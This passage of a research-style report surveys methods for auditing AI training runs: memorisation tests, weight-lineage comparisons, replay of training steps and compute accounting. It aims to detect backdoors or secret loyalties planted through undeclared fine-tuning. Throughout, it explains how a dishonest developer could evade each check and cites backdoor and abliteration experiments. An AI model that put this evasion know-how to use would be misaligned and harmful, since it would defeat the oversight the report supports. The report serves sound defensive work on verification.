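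Their main new test uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just processed than on similar text it has never seen. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 at two consecutive checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.18 to 3.05, so the passage's score rises from 0.02 to 0.15. If many passages from the declared data show a similar rise between these two checkpoints but not between others, the developer probably trained on that data at that point. The auditor only has to run the model on a small sample of passages, so it is practical to test every pair of checkpoints.

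The same scores help to detect data that the developer declared but did not use. The auditor finds the cutoff below which, say, 10% of held-out passages fall when ranked by the rise in their score. Passages used in training should rarely fall below this cutoff, whereas skipped passages should behave like held-out ones. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the declared data, those passages alone would put at least κ × 10% of the declared passages below the cutoff. Rearranging gives an upper limit:

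κ ≤ share of declared passages below the cutoff ÷ share of held-out passages below the cutoff

If 4% of declared passages fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the data. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a high value is a reason to investigate further.

### A seed that depends on the data

A patient cheat could look for a different dataset that would actually lead to the same final weights. They could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the target, or design or reorder batches of data so that each update pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

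To prevent both, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

H is a cryptographic hash function, the *d*s are the pieces of data, and ∘ means joining the results end to end. The developer chooses the number *r* and can vary it to run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document changes the seed, and so the order of all the data. To design a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, someone would need to know the weights at that point in training, but those depend on a seed that is not fixed until the dataset is finished.

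The auditor can then test whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. If that order were wrong, a passage from the latest stretch of data would have an even chance of rising more in score than the median passage in the whole dataset. In a sample of 100 passages, 65 or more would exceed the median by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the seed cannot determine the initial weights, but it can still fix the order of the data. Choi and colleagues allow a new seed with each new dataset, as long as the dataset is large enough that nobody can search through its possible orders.

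### What the tests caught

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose makers had published the exact order of the training data.

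The new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, if calculating the loss on a passage takes a third as much work as training on it. They sample 1% of the data and calculate the loss about four times for each sampled passage. The 1.3% excludes retraining any suspicious segment.

| False transcript | Size of weight changes | Memorisation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | Abrupt jump at the join | Memory of data from before the join disappears |
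| Invented checkpoints, interpolated between real ones | A cheat can split the jump into small steps | The expected peaks are missing |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the data omitted | Not the test used here | Even the 5% omission stood out |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | Spike at that segment | No difference |

The omission test worked on GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but did not give a tight limit for the smallest Pythia model. The memorisation effect was also clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of frontier systems, though those have far more than a billion weights.

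Adding data is the case closest to undeclared fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a different source (computer code). The memorisation test did not detect either addition because the auditor can score only the passages it has. But the extra training moved the weights further than usual, and retraining the segment on the declared data alone produced measurably different weights.

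These additions were large. A segment of 1,000 updates contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was roughly 25 million. The 250 malicious documents in the backdoor experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite would make up less than 0.1% of such a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. A cheat might keep the weight changes looking normal by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one declared, or by leaving out as much declared data as they secretly add. The omission test may catch the second trick if the amounts are large enough.

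The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text as it goes and the developer cannot fix the data and their order in advance. This is a serious gap, since reinforcement learning is often the last stage before release. Memorisation also appears to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

A more recent experiment suggests that the memorisation test offers little protection against someone who trains on the declared data but slightly alters each update. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights, adding to each update a second gradient aimed at changing 100 chosen predictions. The attack changed 86% of them, whether or not the attacker also had to pass a version of the memorisation test. The model had trained on the declared data, so it showed the expected traces. The targets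 were predictions where the model's first choice only narrowly beat its second, so instilling a loyalty that holds across many conversations would presumably need a stronger second gradient.

### Inferring descent from the weights alone

If the developer has lost or withheld the training data, the auditor can still compare the weights of two models to see whether they are related.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the units within a layer being interchangeable. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason for unit 40 in one model to resemble unit 40 in a model trained separately. In a fine-tuned copy, the units normally stay in their original places. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same order in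 both. Among 21 models with the same design, it identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had received 750 billion tokens of further training.

That robustness helps with identifying a stolen model but not with counting training steps, because the test result is "related" whether a model has had one round of fine-tuning or five. Someone can also defeat the test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues have a second version that realigns the units first, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

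Thakur and Khoury's method also works when a model's units have been shuffled, because it compares combinations of weight matrices that shuffling does not change. In a test on the Llama 2 family, two fine-tuned models scored 0.995 and 0.996 against the base model, a third with extensive further training scored 0.336, and seven unrelated models scored below 0.001. The score is the same whichever model comes first, so it cannot be used to tell which model is the parent. The method also does not reconstruct ancestry over several steps.

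Some knowledge of the training data makes it easier to infer which model descends from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) measures the increase in the probability each model assigns to example answers for various tasks. A child should inherit its parent's gains and add a gain on one new task. Across 25 small family trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples and 56% when it had only similar ones. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in most of the trees. The method assumes that the auditor has every model in the tree and a list of every task. If a developer hides an intermediate model, the method assigns its child to the wrong parent, such as the hidden model's own parent.

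Weights can reveal considerably more about merges, because a merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents and the auditor can solve for the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) did this in *modelDNA* using only a sample of the weights. For a merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If a declared merge does not reproduce the released model, the auditor could use this method to test whether X from job 5 was an extra parent, but must include X among the candidates. When they left out one model's true parent, the calculation assigned 44% to a grandparent instead.

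### Could these methods reveal an extra fine-tuning step?

Suppose an auditor has genuine checkpoints from the declared start and end of a training stage, and somebody ran a short undeclared fine-tuning job between them. Tests of descent will correctly show that the second checkpoint comes from the first, but they won't reveal the extra job.

The size of the weight change might give it away, but only if the declared stage was small. In the Olmo 2 1B model, Altaf found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by an amount equal to 9.8% of their size, while preference tuning and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%. Imagine a hidden run that moves the weights by 0.3%, in a direction unrelated to the declared training. The combined changes are:

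√(9.8² + 0.3²) ≈ 9.805%

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5%

The hidden run would be too small to notice in a supervised fine-tuning stage that moved the weights by 9.8%, but it would increase the change by a quarter in a preference-tuning stage that should have moved them by 0.4%. To notice the increase, the auditor would need to know how large the change should have been, either from similar runs or from retraining the stage.

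A light fine-tune can be hard to detect. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified one fine-tuned model as a copy of its parent in a different number format, because the cosine similarity between the two was 0.9998. An auditor with both full checkpoints can avoid this error by converting the parent to the other format and checking whether the result matches the second checkpoint exactly.

Adapters allow a stricter test. If the developer declares a single LoRA adapter with a width of 16, the change to each weight matrix can contain at most 16 independent patterns, apart from rounding errors. The auditor can count these patterns with standard linear algebra. Adding a second, hidden adapter of the same width would usually raise the number to 32, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights would raise it much further. A careful attacker would avoid detection by continuing to train the declared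 adapter on secret data, which keeps the number at 16.

The auditor can also examine what changed, not only how much. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones, finds the strongest directions in the difference, and flags inputs that activate them unusually strongly. It detected implanted backdoors perfectly in five test models. When the researchers withheld the earlier weights, detection remained perfect on two models but was no better than chance on another. Other methods compare the two models' internal activity on ordinary text. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the developers of one such method had an AI agent use the differences to describe what the model had learned from fine-tuning. They tested the method on models with narrow changes, such as implanted false facts.

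These tools are the most promising for detecting a hidden training step, because they do not need the secret data. But the difference between two widely spaced checkpoints also includes all the declared training, which could easily mask a small loyalty. The auditor would have a much better chance with checkpoints saved immediately before and after each short post-training run.

All such comparisons depend on an authentic earlier checkpoint. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested a method for finding models altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Given one altered and one ordinary model, the method ranked the altered one as more suspicious 95% of the time. But anyone could defeat it without further training by also supplying the altered model as the reference, which would make the difference zero. The auditor should compare against a checkpoint that the developer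 sealed before the suspected run could have taken place.

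## Re-running selected parts of training

The most direct way to test whether one checkpoint follows from another is to repeat the training between them. This takes far more compute than comparing weights, but it can catch much smaller changes. If the auditor can reproduce a step exactly, changing even one document in a batch will normally give a different result.

### What the auditor has to restore

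A training program needs more than the weights to continue where it stopped. In ReplayAudit, the system Xia and colleagues built for outsourced fine-tuning, each checkpoint also holds the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the step count, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the dataset. If *S* is this complete state and *x* is a batch of data, one training step is

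(*S*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) → *S*ᵢ

The auditor chooses a step, loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and checks its hash against the sealed record. The developer supplies the batches used after that checkpoint, and the auditor checks their hashes too. The auditor then runs the declared program forward to the chosen step, comparing the new state with the recorded one after every update.

An honestly reported training step can fail to reproduce if the auditor doesn't restore all of the saved state. Suppose an optimiser keeps a running total called momentum. At each step, it multiplies the old momentum by 0.9 and adds the new gradient, then lowers the weight by the learning rate times the new momentum. With a weight of 0.80, a saved momentum of 0.4, a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the momentum becomes 0.86 and the weight becomes 0.714. An auditor who restored only the weight would start from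 zero momentum and get a weight of 0.75.

### Proof-of-Learning and the need for tolerance

Jia and colleagues proposed replay as a check on training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data came between them. A verifier repeats some of the intervals and accepts each one if

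distance between recorded and replayed weights < δ

The tolerance δ is needed because two honest runs rarely give identical weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this tolerance helped forgers produce acceptable records with much less computation than honest training requires.

The differences between honest runs come mainly from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. If a computer kept three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If the two small numbers were added first, the total would be 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Every training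 step contains a vast number of such sums, and each step builds on the result of the last.

A loose tolerance can let through work that nobody did. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested replay on small networks with up to 500,000 weights. They measured the error of a replayed segment relative to how far the weights had moved:

error = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ ÷ ‖replayed end − start‖

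They set the tolerance from honest replays, with a safety margin. For their image classifier, the tolerance varied from 0.05 to 0.84 between runs. One simulated cheat stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment and submitted the unfinished weights. It passed because its error of 0.58 was below that run's tolerance of 0.65.

SciCheck also has a statistical test that looks for unusual gradients without re-running anything. The test missed cheats who copied the statistics of genuine training, so replay provided nearly all the protection against invented steps. Checking a run took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first had to train a reference model.

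Su and colleagues' OVIG sets a tighter limit by comparing gradients instead of weights. Some optimiser operations, such as capping large gradients, can shrink the trace that a deviation leaves in the weights. OVIG first runs honest training on different kinds of GPU to measure how much the gradients normally differ. It compares the whole spread of differences, because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights.

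With the training settings held fixed, OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. It stopped every attack tested, including the attack with a second gradient that had got past the memorisation test. Attackers who kept their changes within the limit could not alter the predictions they targeted. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting initial calibration. Its guarantee covers only deviations visible in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimiser's saved state.

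### What exact replay demands

If a replay reproduces the original bit for bit, the auditor needs no tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues call a program deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same kind of machine with the same software, and they reserve "reproducible" for programs that also give the same result on different hardware.

Deterministic training is already practical. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every one exactly. Their full recording system slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50%, depending on text length, almost entirely because it made the calculations deterministic. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic calculation can reduce throughput by up to 37.9% in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, and describes a way to recover some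 of the loss.

Some developers already accept this tradeoff and train deterministically for their own reasons, such as making expensive experiments repeatable. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. But PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform, so an auditor who wants to replay a run two years later may need the old software and the same model of chip. The audit rules should therefore require the developer to keep both available.

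Making training reproducible across different hardware slows it much more. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. They also kept the data in the same order regardless of the number of machines. An auditor can therefore repeat the whole cluster's work on one device by processing each GPU's share in turn. Training ran about five times slower than an optimised version on the same six machines.

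At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, replaying one step would take roughly 15 minutes on a single GPU of the type used for training. Checking a step halfway between two saved checkpoints would take about 12 hours, because the auditor would have to replay the 50 steps since the earlier checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the roughly 85,000 steps among many volunteers. A company that keeps its model secret could not do that, but it could give an auditor access to a cluster.

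A fivefold slowdown would be hard to justify for pretraining a frontier model. Determinism on fixed hardware is more realistic, especially in post-training, where runs are shorter.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a run has *N* steps, of which *k* would fail a replay, and the auditor picks *s* at random after the developer has sealed the records. The chance of picking at least one bad step is

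1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate:

| Bad steps | Chance of rejection with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

If somebody trains on one secret batch and then continues honestly, the run contains only one bad step, however long it lasts. The later steps don't fail when re-run, because each is a correct calculation from the altered weights.

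Replaying from a checkpoint makes an auditor more likely to cover a skipped update, because the auditor also checks the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. Xia and colleagues calculate that, with checkpoints every five steps, replaying to ten randomly chosen steps would cover at least one of five skipped updates 55% of the time in the pattern they tested, compared with 22.8% if the auditor checked only the chosen steps.

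Sampling works well against someone who fakes a large part of a run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the run is invented, 29 checks would detect it at least 95% of the time. But if someone tampers with only one segment, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, the team's usual ten checks would include that segment only 1.5 to 12% of the time.

An auditor's chance of finding the secret data behind a hidden loyalty depends on how that data is spread across updates. Suppose someone adds the 250 malicious documents from the earlier backdoor experiment to a pretraining run, and the auditor replays a random 1% of the updates. The auditor has about a 92% chance of replaying at least one of the documents if each is in a different update, but only a 1% chance if all 250 are in the same one. Together they would take up less than 4% of the tokens in one Olmo 3 update. A model might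 not learn a lasting behaviour from a single update, but the auditor can't assume this.

It is better to replay short post-training stages in full and use sampling only for pretraining. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took roughly 977,000 GPU-hours, while one of its supervised fine-tuning trials took about 9,200, or about 1% as many. Replaying that whole trial would leave no unchecked step in which to hide a batch. Reinforcement learning stages can be much longer, so replaying them in full may take too much compute.

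### Checking the most unusual steps first

ReplayAudit tries to reduce the number of checks by looking for unusual steps. It ranks steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then draws up to about 80% of its sample from the top 15% and the rest from the remaining steps.

Xia and colleagues first tried it on a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false report of how far the weights had moved at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. After the records were sealed, the auditor drew ten steps at random to replay. The first seven passed, but at step 35 the record showed a movement of zero, while the replay showed about 0.085. The audit stopped there after about 145 seconds, while the original training took 363 seconds. Separate checks targeted at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

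They then measured the savings on a 1.5-billion-weight model, also trained for 100 steps. Each comparison used enough checks for at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step directly:

| Bad steps | Random checks | Guided checks | Median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the learning rate multiplied by four | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| 10 with the learning rate multiplied by four | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
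| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The guided method did worse on skipped updates because the auditor used 15 of the 46 checks on the top 15% of the ranking, which contained no skipped updates.

A real auditor could not count on the savings. Xia and colleagues knew where the bad steps were when they calculated how many checks each method needed, and they timed all the audits on a single honest run. The developer also supplies the figures used for the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the bad steps with ordinary-looking ones in 200-step runs, the guided method needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random sampling. An auditor who suspects the developer should therefore choose what to check mostly at random and treat unusual figures as a reason for extra checks.

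One of their controls matters more for secret loyalties than any of these savings. Their large simulation of different attacks included a case where the developer had sealed and declared harmful training data. The detection rate was correctly zero, because the steps were exactly as declared. Replay can confirm that a model trained on a particular file, but someone still has to read the file to find out whether its contents are harmful.

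### Replaying while the model trains

In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma move the replay to the developer's own machines. Software running beside the training program fingerprints the weights, optimiser state and data at every update. After recording an update, it uses the record to generate an unpredictable number, which determines whether it replays the update immediately. It replays about 1% of updates. The software signs each record with a single-use key and adds it to a hash chain.

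The fingerprints expose secret training between two recorded updates. But if somebody records one batch and trains on another, the fingerprint at the end of each update still matches the one at the start of the next, and only a replay can expose the substitution.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At a 1% replay rate, it caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack. It detected added data much better than Choi and colleagues' statistical tests did. However, the changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to find by random sampling. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but they could detect every altered version from its fingerprint.

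The auditor needs very little computing power, because a single processor core can check the finished record. The auditor also doesn't have to see the training program, only evidence that the same program ran throughout. This helps protect trade secrets, but someone still has to read the program if it might be designed to deceive.

The main weakness is the software that does the signing. It runs on the developer's machines, and its code is scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. This may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, their intended use, but it is a lot to assume about an AI company with skilled engineers and months to study the program. They also describe a version that relies on cryptographic proofs instead of scrambled code, but they did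 not use it for their practical system because it is slower.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, training programs usually discard the model's answers after using them for an update, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026). An auditor can replay such an update only if the developer has kept the answers and their scores. Storage should not be a serious obstacle, because a billion tokens at four bytes each take 4 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the size of Olmo 3 32B's weights.

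With these records, the auditor can check that the answers and scores produce the recorded change in the weights. But this doesn't show that the model generated the answers. Somebody could have added text praising a politician, given it a high score and recorded it as the model's output. So the auditor also has to load the checkpoint that supposedly generated an answer, generate the answer again from the same prompt and random seed, and recompute its score.

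It is hard to make a model generate the same answer twice. Models usually process requests in batches to save time, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. This can cause a tiny rounding difference, which may change one word and then affect every word after it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on a 7-billion-weight model in which changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU altered the length of answers by thousands of tokens.

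Engineers have made considerable progress in making runs reproducible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-weight model, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, brought that reduction down to about 34%. Working with another project, slime, they then made an entire reinforcement learning run reproducible.

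A related problem arises because developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes this difference by fixing the order in which numbers are added, so both programs assign exactly the same probabilities even when they split the model over different numbers of GPUs.

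Exact replay of reinforcement learning is therefore possible, but there is little evidence of how well it catches cheating. The tests of ReplayAudit, Training Witnesses and OPEN-1B all used fixed datasets. Replay is also harder when models search the web or run code during training, because a website may respond differently the next day. The developer would have to save the original responses, and the auditor would need a way to check that they were genuine. If a language model does the scoring, the auditor also needs its exact weights and instructions.

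### Branches that nobody recorded

A successful replay shows that the record of a training step is accurate. To show that the steps form one history, the auditor also has to check that each step starts where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as described, does not do this, so a cheat could submit segments from one honest run and the final model from another. Comparing hashes where the segments meet, and comparing the final hash with that of the submitted model, would prevent this.

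Even a complete chain can have an unrecorded branch. In the five-job example, the auditor could successfully replay every step of jobs 1 to 4 and confirm that customers receive C-final. Job 5 started from a copy of C-final and produced the new model X, which changed nothing in the first four jobs. If the developer deleted the record of job 5, replaying the other jobs would not reveal it. X could still be in use inside the company, or generating training text for the next model.

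Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using replay to help detect undeclared training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every saved copy to a declared training run. Replaying part of that run would test whether it could have produced those weights. A secret run would leave copies that the developer could not explain.

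This method starts from what the chips held rather than from the developer's list of runs, so it can reveal a run the developer left out. But it works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, and it is better at detecting large runs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 100 of them. They would almost certainly find a secret run on 1,000 chips, provided each chip had saved a copy during the run. If the run used only eight chips, they would have about an 8% chance of examining one of them. Shavit designed the scheme for large-scale training and says it does not cover small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing large models.

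## Compute accounting: comparing declared work with total capacity

A developer can delete every record of a secret training run, but the chips used for it could not have done other work at full speed at the same time. Compute accounting relies on this limit. The auditor calculates how many hours the developer's chips could have run, subtracts the hours accounted for by declared work, and examines the remainder.

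*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines the procedure. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders check the registry, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The auditor knows about every machine.
2. The auditor knows how much those machines could do.
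3. Every declared workload ran and was as large as the developer says.
4. The declared workloads used nearly all of the capacity.

If all four hold, nobody carried out a large undeclared run, but a smaller one is still possible. If 5% of the capacity remains unexplained, for example, any undeclared run that used less than that could have happened.

### Counting the machines and their hours

The auditor has to establish the first premise separately, through the searches for hidden sites and cloud accounts described earlier, because a hidden data centre would be missing from both the declared work and the capacity total.

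Calculating total capacity for the second premise requires accounting for changes in the number of chips over time. Suppose a cluster starts a 90-day period with 18,000 chips and receives 2,000 more halfway through. It has 41.04 million chip-hours available. An auditor who used the final count for the whole period would get 43.2 million and might accuse the developer of hiding 2.16 million chip-hours that never existed. Using the opening count would give 38.88 million, and the auditor could overlook the same amount of real work.

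The auditor therefore needs dated inventories. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US government's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site now, although one category of approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who had sold or moved those chips would struggle to comply.

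The auditor also needs the chips' peak speed to convert between chip-hours and operations. Baker and colleagues warn against accepting the manufacturer's figure without checking it, since a manufacturer could collude with a developer, especially one in the same country. If the manufacturer understated the speed by 10%, the declared work would seem to explain about 11% more chip-hours than it used. The auditor could check the figure by comparing the chips with known ones, or by opening some up and scanning them.

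### Inflated declarations

A dishonest developer may want to exaggerate its declared work to account for the hours that a secret run used. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The developer could claim to have run the same job, or nearly the same job, more often than it did. It could pad the declared program with calculations that nothing depends on, and then skip them. It could also declare that a large model answered millions of requests when the answers came from a calculation that used much less compute.

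The auditor can search for near-duplicate jobs to catch repeated claims, and can catch answers produced with little compute by asking for the model's intermediate results, which are harder to predict than the final text. Padded code is the hardest of these to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest using software to look for unused calculations and checking whether the finished model performs as well as a model trained with that much compute should.

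Some jobs in an AI data centre, such as physics simulations, have nothing to do with AI. The auditor can re-run parts of a simulation between saved states, much as it would replay training, or ask the developer to move such work to ordinary processors.

The third premise also depends partly on the fourth. Forging a convincing training record may take a lot of computation, and Baker and colleagues count a tight compute account among the defences against forgery. But the account is tight only if the declared jobs are real, so the auditor has to build confidence in the account and the declared jobs together, starting with the jobs that are easiest to replay.

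### The balance

For any period, the auditor can write the account as

available chip-hours = declared training + experiments + serving users + idle time + failures + unexplained remainder

The developer may declare training in operations, not hours. Baker and colleagues convert one into the other with

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Take a cluster of 20,000 chips over 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The developer declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the run explains

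10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.35) = 7.94 million chip-hours

At 45%, it explains 6.17 million. The other entries below are invented, and the auditor has measured them directly in chip-hours.

| Millions of chip-hours | At 35% utilisation | At 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 43.20 | 43.20 |
| Declared training run | 7.94 | 6.17 |
| Experiments | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| Serving users | 9.50 | 9.50 |
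| Idle time | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Failures | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.56 | 2.33 |

The remainder quadruples, from 1.3% of capacity to 5.4%, although the cluster has not changed. The increase of 1.77 million chip-hours is almost twice what the Olmo team used to pretrain its 32-billion-weight model. The uncertainty would be larger if the developer had declared its experiments in operations too, because moving from 35% to 45% cuts the hours that any such entry explains by 22%.

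### Choosing a utilisation figure

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have written the program. For training, about 50% is common. Speed can vary even during a steady run. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training changed by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

A rough estimate for Olmo 3 32B comes out much lower. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. For many large language models, they give the approximation

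FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

With 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips were H100s, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the 977,000 GPU-hours of pretraining could have supplied 3.48 × 10^24 FLOP. Average utilisation was therefore about 30%. That average includes any time the chips spent waiting after a crash, so utilisation was higher while training was running.

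Baker and colleagues want an auditor who is unsure of a developer's utilisation to assume a high figure. Otherwise, a developer that achieved 45% but claimed 35% could hide 1.77 million chip-hours of secret work. But this assumption would also cause false alarms, because an honest developer that achieved 35% would have the same 1.77 million chip-hours to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best figure achievable in practice instead of an extreme one, and perhaps helping slower developers improve their programs.

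An auditor with access to the program can avoid much of this guesswork by timing a replay. If 100 updates take 50 minutes on the same number and type of chips as the original run, a run of 100,000 updates should take about 35 days. A dishonest developer might submit a slower version of its program, so the auditor should compare the replay's speed with the timestamps in the sealed training log and, if possible, with network records.

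### Repeated calculations

Training a model on a batch of data involves a forward pass through the network, which produces predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some of them and recalculate them when needed.

The Commission's approximation includes six operations per weight and token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two more, so the chips perform eight operations for every six that the developer declares, or 1.33 times as many.

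Engineers therefore measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation counts each distinct operation once, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts the repeats. The auditor must not mix them. The 45% in the example above is model FLOP utilisation, so any time spent on repeats has already lowered it. An auditor who also multiplied the declared operations by 1.33 would count the repeats twice and calculate 8.23 million chip-hours instead of 6.17 million.

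The correction is necessary if the auditor has estimated the total operations that the chips performed, for instance from their power use. Suppose that total is 1.5 × 10^25 and the developer declares a run of 10^25. About 1.7 × 10^24 operations remain unexplained if the auditor accepts that the program repeated every forward pass, and 5 × 10^24 if the auditor allows no repeats. Baker and colleagues treat a zero allowance as the most cautious choice, but note that forbidding repeats would make training considerably less efficient. An agreed limit on repeats would be a compromise. The two kinds of utilisation are normally the same when a model is serving users, because that involves no backward pass.

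### Restarts and number formats

After a crash, a job restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the updates it had not saved. The approximation based on training tokens doesn't count this repeated work, because the repeated tokens contribute to the final model only once.

Suppose a job on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, crashes once a day and takes 15 minutes to restart. Each crash loses half an hour of training on average, plus the 15-minute restart, so about 3% of the job's compute, or 7,500 chip-hours a day, is wasted. The Olmo team used 224 GPUs to extend its best run, so losing a whole day to instability there would waste 5,376 GPU-hours.

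A developer could also blame crashes for time that it spent on something else, so the auditor should check each claimed crash against the job's records. For example, if the log shows updates 4,000 to 4,200 twice, the auditor can allow for 200 extra updates.

Number formats can cause a much larger error, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission tells developers to count operations equally in every format, so an auditor can't tell from a declaration of 10^25 FLOP which peak speed to use. At 45% utilisation, the run takes 6.17 million chip-hours at the 16-bit peak but only 3.09 million at the 8-bit peak. A developer that trained in 8-bit and declared 16-bit could hide about 3 million chip-hours.

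Few programs use one number format throughout, and utilisation often falls when peak throughput rises. The resolved configuration should show which format each part of the calculation used, and an exact replay with the wrong format would normally fail.

### Where laboratories spend their compute

The example gave experiments more hours than the declared training run, and published estimates suggest this is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. OpenAI's budget for this compute was $5 billion in 2024, compared with $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax.

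In its OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI counted a run as "final" only if it produced the released version of a model, which leaves out the smaller trial runs that prepared for it. So about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's research compute went to trials, failed attempts, data generation and other work. An auditor who could measure that work only to within 5% could be off by $226 million, nearly half the cost of all the final runs.

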